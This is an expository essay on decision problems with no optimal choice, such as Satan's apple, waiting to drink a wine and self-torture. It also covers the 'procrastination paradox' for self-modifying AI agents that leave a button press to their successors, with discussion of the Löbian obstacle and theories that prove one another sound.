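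A modest ability to form intentions can sometimes replace binding. In another footnote, Arntzenius and colleagues describe Fred, who must say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions and wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects the outcome, so he has no reason to prefer either, and he says "0" every time. They think he was irrational if he could have made success more likely by forming an intention at the start to say "1" but didn't. Fred would never have a reason to break this intention, whereas the drinker who intends to stop on day 1,000 has a reason to break hers, because she can get a better glass by stopping on day 1,001.

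### Is the inability to bind an excuse?

Meacham objects to the way Arntzenius and colleagues defend standard decision theory. He formulates their defence as the Binding Principle: a counterintuitive result does not count against a theory of choice if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. In his sense, agents can bind themselves if they have extra options that settle their later choices. Willpower is not enough, because an agent who always follows standard theory could not carry out a plan that the theory then forbids.

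He first shows that the principle would affect other disputes. In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if she expected the chooser to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. A second box always contains $1,000. Causal decision theorists take both boxes, since the money is already in place, and usually leave with $1,000. Evidential decision theorists take only the first and usually leave with a million. Causal theorists can reply that if both boxes were transparent, evidential theorists would also take both and usually leave with $1,000. But an evidential theorist would commit to taking one box if she could bind herself beforehand, so under the Binding Principle this result doesn't count against her theory. Causal theory has no such excuse if the predictor made her prediction before the chooser was born, because a causal theorist would then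 take both boxes even if she could bind herself. Causal theorists who use the principle to answer Satan's apple therefore can't also use the transparent-box reply in Newcomb's problem.

The principle would also excuse some strange behaviour. Meacham discusses a man halfway between Damascus and Aleppo who knows that Death has predicted which city he will be in and is waiting there. As he walks toward Aleppo, he grows more confident that Death is there and turns back, and the same happens on the way to Damascus. He wanders tired and thirsty for about four hours, until he must hurry to the nearer city to escape Death's jackals. If he could bind himself to a choice, he would walk to one of the cities.

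These consequences do not refute the principle, and a causal theorist could accept some of them. Meacham's main objection is that letting an agent bind herself changes her problem by adding options. Eve would do well with those options, but that does not improve the advice she gets without them. He grants that the excuse would be fair if no decision rule could save her without binding, but some rules can. His example is cohesive decision theory, under which an agent follows the overall strategy that looks best from her initial beliefs, and so does what she would have bound herself to do. He admits that this theory also has odd consequences. For instance, it implies that an alcoholic who would enjoy an evening at the bar without drinking should go, even if she expects to drink once there.

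Cohesive decision theory, like Pollock's rule, allows the wine drinker to put off the wine forever. When no option is best, Meacham permits any near-optimal one or, if utility has no upper bound, any above some very large utility. With a margin of 0.001, the drinker of the bounded wine may follow any plan to drink on day 999 or later. But on day 999 she may switch to a plan to drink on day 2,000, and she may keep switching to later plans in the same way. Meacham notes that his rule likewise permits Eve to stop but doesn't require it. Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen have proposed stricter rules, under which an agent who planned to stop must do so, at least in some conditions. A drinker who follows a strict rule will get her wine. But she would do better with a rule that allowed one postponement, and better still with one that allowed two, so she has no best rule to adopt.

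### Sure losses with sensible preferences

Satan's apple also bears on money-pump arguments, which try to show that certain preferences are irrational because someone could exploit them for a sure gain. A person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each of three exchanges and end up with what she had at first, minus the fees. Eve's preferences contain no such cycle, but a trader can still exploit her. Suppose she plans to take every piece, which is worth −9. She will pay to exchange this plan for taking none, then for taking piece 1, then for taking pieces 1 and 2, and so on. If the exchanges speed up so that they all fit within an hour, she ends the hour with every piece, as she originally planned, but has lost the fees.

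If nothing is wrong with Eve's preferences, then a sure loss of this kind does not prove that an agent's preferences are irrational. Arntzenius and colleagues hold that the closely related Dutch book arguments, which rely on sets of bets that guarantee a loss, have no force in infinite cases. Restricting money-pump arguments to finitely many trades seems reasonable too, because the person with cyclic preferences is worse off after three trades, while Eve would profit if the trading stopped after any finite number of trades and the fees were small enough. But defenders of money pumps then need to explain why this restriction matters, since a loss after infinitely many trades is just as certain.

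Bales, in *Bad Apples and Broken Ladders*, defends causal decision theory against two arguments that it leads agents to bad results, and asks what such an argument would need to succeed. One defence is that Eve has no best series of choices. If a series were irrational whenever she could foresee a better one, even stopping after a million pieces would be irrational, whatever decision theory she followed. This answers a critic who objects to every avoidable loss, but a critic could object only to large ones. Stopping after a million pieces means missing only a tiny sliver of apple, while taking them all leaves Eve nine units worse off than eating nothing. A causal theorist could instead restrict the theory to finite series of choices, but it would then offer Eve no advice.

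### Is waiting for the wine procrastination?

The blog post *Rational procrastination* describes Professor Procrastinate, who has an overdue phone call to make but keeps playing the online game Farmville. He values present pleasure more than future pleasure, so at noon he prefers to play now and call in the afternoon. In the afternoon, he prefers to keep playing for the same reason. The drinker has no such bias, and her ranking of the days never changes. A steady preference for earlier pleasures would help her, because there would then be a best day to drink the bounded wine.

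The professor's later reasoning is closer to hers. He realizes that he controls only his present choice, and its value depends on what he does next. If he expects to make the call later, he should play now. If he expects never to make it, he should call now. But as he reaches for the phone, he concludes that he would be just as willing to call later, so he may as well play. Once he returns to the game, he is no longer confident that he will call. *Rational procrastination* calls this an unstable decision problem and holds that causal decision theory gives no recommendation for it. Evidential decision theory would probably favour calling, because it in effect compares always being productive with never being productive.

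The same instability arises for the wine without any bias toward the present. If the drinker gives herself a 10 percent chance of drinking on each later day, she is certain to drink eventually and should wait. But if her chance of drinking on day *n* is only 1/2ⁿ, her chance of ever drinking after day 10 is less than 1 in 1,000, and she should drink on day 10. In models of deliberation, an agent revises such probabilities step by step, raising the probability of whichever act looks better. With a common updating rule, the process can settle only if the drinker is certain, for each day, whether she would drink or wait. Even then, it may settle on a bad choice, because the rule multiplies the existing probabilities and so can never raise the probability of an act from zero, however much better that act would be.

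Evidential reasoning would get her a drink, but perhaps a poor one. If she takes waiting on day 1 as strong evidence that she will wait on every other day, she should drink at once, even though that gets her the worst glass on offer. For the bounded wine, she should drink on day 1 whenever waiting would leave her with less than a 1/2 chance of ever drinking.

*Rational procrastination* also mentions a practical remedy, which is for the professor to bet a colleague that he will make the call by four o'clock. The drinker could use a similar penalty. With the bounded wine, a fine of 0.001 for leaving the bottle closed after day 1,000 outweighs all the improvement still to come. With the wine worth *n*, she could recover any single fine by waiting longer, so she would need a daily fine of more than 1.

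White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, discusses the philosopher Warren Quinn's self-torturer, whose problem has finitely many steps. A man wears a device that sends an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may advance the dial by one setting and receive $10,000, but he may never turn it back. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers the next one. But at setting 1,000 he is in so much pain that he would return all ten million dollars to be back at 0. His preferences therefore form a cycle, unlike the drinker's. If she had only 1,000 days, she would drink on the last.

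Many philosophers advise the self-torturer to choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it. White objects that this cannot explain what goes wrong when a man with no plan ends up at 1,000, since he has broken no plan. White thinks we should judge the man's choices by the plans that would have been reasonable for him at the start, whether or not he adopted one. In *What’s a rational self-torturer to do?*, Portmore argues that advancing may always be the optimal choice without always being what the man ought to do.

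White's proposal works less well for the wine. No reasonable plan takes the self-torturer to setting 1,000, so he has gone wrong if he gets there. But however long the drinker has waited, a plan to wait longer would have been at least as reasonable at the start. The proposal therefore counts against never drinking, but not against waiting on any particular day. White also discusses Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman's view that a pattern of choices can be irrational even if no single choice in it is. That view seems to fit the drinker, although it relies on the kind of norm for whole sequences that Arntzenius and colleagues reject. The drinker is also open to a criticism that the self-torturer can avoid, because she has a reason to wait only if she will eventually drink, while he prefers the next setting whether or not he will stop later.

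## The procrastination paradox: agents that leave the task to their successors

A drinker who waits another day relies on her later self to open the bottle. Researchers in artificial intelligence have studied a related problem about programs that rewrite themselves or build their own replacements. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, call it the procrastination paradox, after a person who always plans to do some piece of work "later". The agents in this paradox never do the task, even though they have an optimal act available, unlike the wine drinker.

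### Why an agent has to trust its successor

A program that can rewrite its own code can't assume that its future versions will choose well, since a bad rewrite could leave it with worse rules for choosing. Fallenstein and Soares therefore treat the future version as part of the environment, whose behaviour the agent has to predict. Their agent has a default action and a component that suggests alternatives. The agent does not fully trust this component, so it follows a suggestion only after verifying the component's proof that the alternative has at least as high an expected utility as the default.

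Suppose the suggestion is to build a successor that works in the same way. The successor will take either its own default action or one that it has proved to be at least as good. If everything the successor proves is true, it will do at least as well as its default, so the agent can approve it whenever that default is good enough. But before approving it, the agent must prove that everything the successor proves is true.

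In logic, a theory is a set of axioms together with everything that follows from them. Peano arithmetic, for example, is a standard theory of the whole numbers under addition and multiplication. A theory is consistent if it does not prove a contradiction, and it is sound if everything it proves about the whole numbers is true. Soundness is the stronger condition, because a consistent theory can still prove something false.

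If the agent and its successor use the same theory, the agent cannot prove that theory sound. Such a proof would also show that the theory is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory that contains enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Things get worse if the theory assumes its own soundness as an axiom. According to *Löb's Theorem*, a theory that proves "if P is provable here, then P is true" also proves P itself. As Fallenstein and Soares point out, the agent could then prove that every action, however bad, is at least as good as its successor's default. This difficulty, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) call the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, prevents such an agent from approving even an exact copy of itself.

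### The button

In Fallenstein and Soares's example, an agent wants a button to be pressed at some time and doesn't care when. Let the outcome be worth 1 if anyone ever presses it and 0 otherwise. At each step the agent can press the button, which is its default, or leave it alone, in which case its successor faces the same choice at the next step. Suppose that each agent accepts whatever its successor proves. The first agent can then reason as follows:

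1. The next agent will press the button unless it has proved that a later agent will.
2. Whatever the next agent proves is true.
3. So if I leave the button alone, some later agent will press it.
4. Leaving it alone is therefore worth 1, the same as pressing it now.

Since leaving the button alone is at least as good as the default, the agent may do so, and it does. Every later agent reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button, and each agent has reached a false conclusion.

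An agent that uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, avoids this mistake. It cannot prove step 2 about a successor that also uses ZFC, so it takes its default action and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox. The difficulty is letting an agent approve safe successors without also letting it leave the button to them.

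### An infinite series of theories

The agents could instead use different theories, with each agent's theory proving the next agent's theory sound. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff constructed an infinite series of this kind. Benja Fallenstein notes in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that these theories are consistent but unsound. Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong proved that the unsoundness is unavoidable, and Yudkowsky's 2013 note on the procrastination paradox includes their theorem. If every theory in an infinite series extends Peano arithmetic and proves the next one sound, all of them have only nonstandard models.

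A model of a theory is a structure in which its axioms are true. The standard model of Peano arithmetic consists of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. A nonstandard model also satisfies the axioms, but it adds "numbers" that are each greater than every ordinary one. If a theory has only nonstandard models, at least one of its axioms is false of the ordinary numbers, so the theory is unsound.

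One can prove this with Gödel's theorem for any series that a program could list. Let D be the statement that some such series begins with a sound theory. Suppose D is true, and call the theories in that series T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. Let S be the true statement that each theory from T₁ onward proves the next one sound. T₀ is sound, so it cannot prove that S is false, and adding S to T₀ therefore produces no contradiction. T₀ also proves that T₁ is sound, so T₀ and S together prove D, with the series that starts at T₁ as the example.

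It follows that Peano arithmetic and D are consistent with each other. But this argument used only Peano arithmetic and D, so the theory that combines them proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, that theory is inconsistent, and D is false. No series of this kind begins with a sound theory, and since any of its members could serve as the starting point, none of them is sound. (In the full proof, "sound" covers only statements up to a fixed level of complexity, because arithmetic cannot define truth for all its statements at once.)

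In the button problem, the whole numbers stand for time steps. Each agent's theory proves that someone will press the button at some later step. This is true in a nonstandard model, where the press occurs at a step that no one could reach by counting, so the agents never run into a contradiction that would alert them to their mistake. An agent can even work through the proof search of any particular later agent and prove that this agent won't press the button. These results rule out a press at step 1, step 2 and every other ordinary step, but they don't contradict the claim that a press occurs at some step.

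### Successors that come to an end

One reply to the paradox is that the agents' reasoning has no base case. Each agent shows that someone will press the button if the next agent's conclusion is correct, but no agent shows that any particular agent will press it. If the sequence of successors must end, the last agent has no successor to rely on and has to press the button itself.

Fallenstein and Soares describe a chain of theories that ends in this way. T₀ is ZFC, T₁ adds axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same axioms about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅, and so on down to an agent that uses T₀, which can't approve a successor. The agents could put off pressing the button for at most seven steps. Fallenstein and Soares find the chain unsatisfactory because the agent can rewrite itself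 only seven times.

The reply correctly identifies the mistake. Some who give this reply add that the paradox is harmless because no real line of successors is infinite. Others answer that even in the infinite case, a person would see at once that the button will stay unpressed if everyone leaves it to someone else. A formal account of good reasoning should explain how we see this. Requiring the line to end prevents the mistake, but an agent would still need a way to trust its successors when the line has no fixed end.

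*Self-referential theories* (Alexander 2020) proves results that partly support the demand for a base case. Theories that state one another's truth can all be true if every chain of such statements ends. If the theories also include one another's exact rules and some basic facts about computable ordinals, which measure the length of such chains, every chain must end. Without the facts about ordinals, some chains can be endless, but this does not help the agents with the button, because the theorem on infinite series still excludes any endless chain that a program could list. A program that builds successors by a fixed rule produces a chain of that kind.

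### Goals that an agent can check

An agent may not need to know that its successor's theory is sound. Fallenstein constructs an infinite series of sound theories in which each proves only that the next one is consistent. Consistency is enough if the goal is that something never happens, such as "do not destroy the world". If the world were destroyed at some step, and a computer could simulate events up to that step, then Peano arithmetic could prove that the world had been destroyed. A theory that also proved this would never happen would be inconsistent. So if the successor's theory is consistent, the agent can believe its proofs that the world will never be destroyed.

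The same argument fails for the button. The claim that someone will press it is false only if nobody ever does, and checking a finite number of steps cannot establish that. A consistent theory can therefore prove the claim even if it is false.

Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes that self-modifying programs should accept a change only if it comes with a proof that a small trusted checker can verify. In one example, the proof must show that a change to the rules of a program that runs other programs preserves its existing behaviour. The checker allows a new rule under which applying the number 2 to 3 and 4 multiplies all three to give 24, because 1 + 2 still gives 3. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result. Each change must meet this condition when it is made, so no version of the program can meet it by relying on what a later version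 will do. The rules for accepting changes can also change, subject to a check one level up. Amin lists the proof theory of such repeated reflection among the open questions.

### Probabilities, discounting and the risk of failure

Replacing proofs with probabilities does not remove the paradox. Fallenstein and Soares report that almost the same argument applies to a system by Christiano and others that assigns probabilities to statements. It also applies to reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about how likely a program is to give a certain output, even if the program consults the oracle. Suppose each agent presses the button if the oracle's probability that a later agent will press it is below 1, and may otherwise press it or not. Let *q*ₙ be the oracle's probability that agent *n* or a later agent presses the button.

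If *q*ₙ were below 1, the chance that an agent after *n* presses would also be below 1. Agent *n* would then press the button, which would make *q*ₙ equal to 1. So *q*ₙ must be 1 for every *n*. But this does not require any agent to press. If none does, *q*ₙ only has to equal *q*ₙ₊₁, and it does because both are 1. The oracle can therefore assign probability 1 to a press that never occurs.

Discounting does change the choice. If each step of delay multiplies the value of a press by 0.99, pressing now is worth 1 and leaving the button to a successor is worth at most 0.99, so the agent can no longer argue that waiting is at least as good. A 1 percent chance that the successor breaks down and ends the line has the same effect, because that failure is permanent. If a successor might merely miss the button, and the agents after it would keep trying, someone would still press it with probability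 1 and waiting would be as good as pressing now.

A comment in the discussion of *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* argues that the paradox is not severe and that it shows only that utility must be semicontinuous over time. For the button, this means never pressing it must be worth at least as much as the limit of a press's value as the press is delayed indefinitely. Without discounting, the condition fails, because a press is worth 1 at every step, which makes the limit 1, and never pressing is worth 0. With discounting, the limit is also 0, so the condition holds.

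The bounded wine fails the same condition because of its discontinuity at infinity. If an agent has finitely many options at each step, the condition also guarantees that some plan is optimal, so it would remove both problems. But it restricts what an agent may want. Someone who wants a button pressed, and doesn't care when, has a clear goal, and it seems odd to forbid that goal because some agents reason badly about it.

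### How the button differs from the wine

Without discounting, pressing the button now is an optimal act, because no outcome is worth more than 1. Planning to press it at step 10 is also optimal if the agent will carry out the plan. No agent would have a reason to abandon the policy of pressing the button whenever it is still unpressed, because under that policy waiting would also lead to a press. The wine drinker has no such policy for her daily choices.

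The agents fail because they trust their successors to press the button and have no good reason to. If an agent knew that none of its successors would press the button, it would press it immediately. The drinker may be right to trust her later self, because she may in fact drink later. But no day is the best one to drink the wine, and that would still be true if she knew her future choices or committed to a day in advance.

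Some writers also use the name "procrastination paradox" for a button that gives an agent *t* units of utility if the agent presses it after *t* steps, which is equivalent to the unbounded version of the wine problem. In a bounded version, the button gives 1 − 1/2ᵗ. One proposed robot rates each situation by the most utility it could still obtain from there, and so waits forever. The robot is mistaken about its own future, since it will never collect anything by following this rule. Correcting this mistake would still not determine when it should press, because pressing one step later is always better. Marcus Hutter, known for AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal agent, has also remarked that an agent with an unlimited horizon and no discounting can postpone reward forever.

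A small change turns the first button into the second kind of problem. If pressing after *n* steps is worth 1 + 0.001*n*, even an agent that could predict all its successors perfectly would have no optimal time to press.
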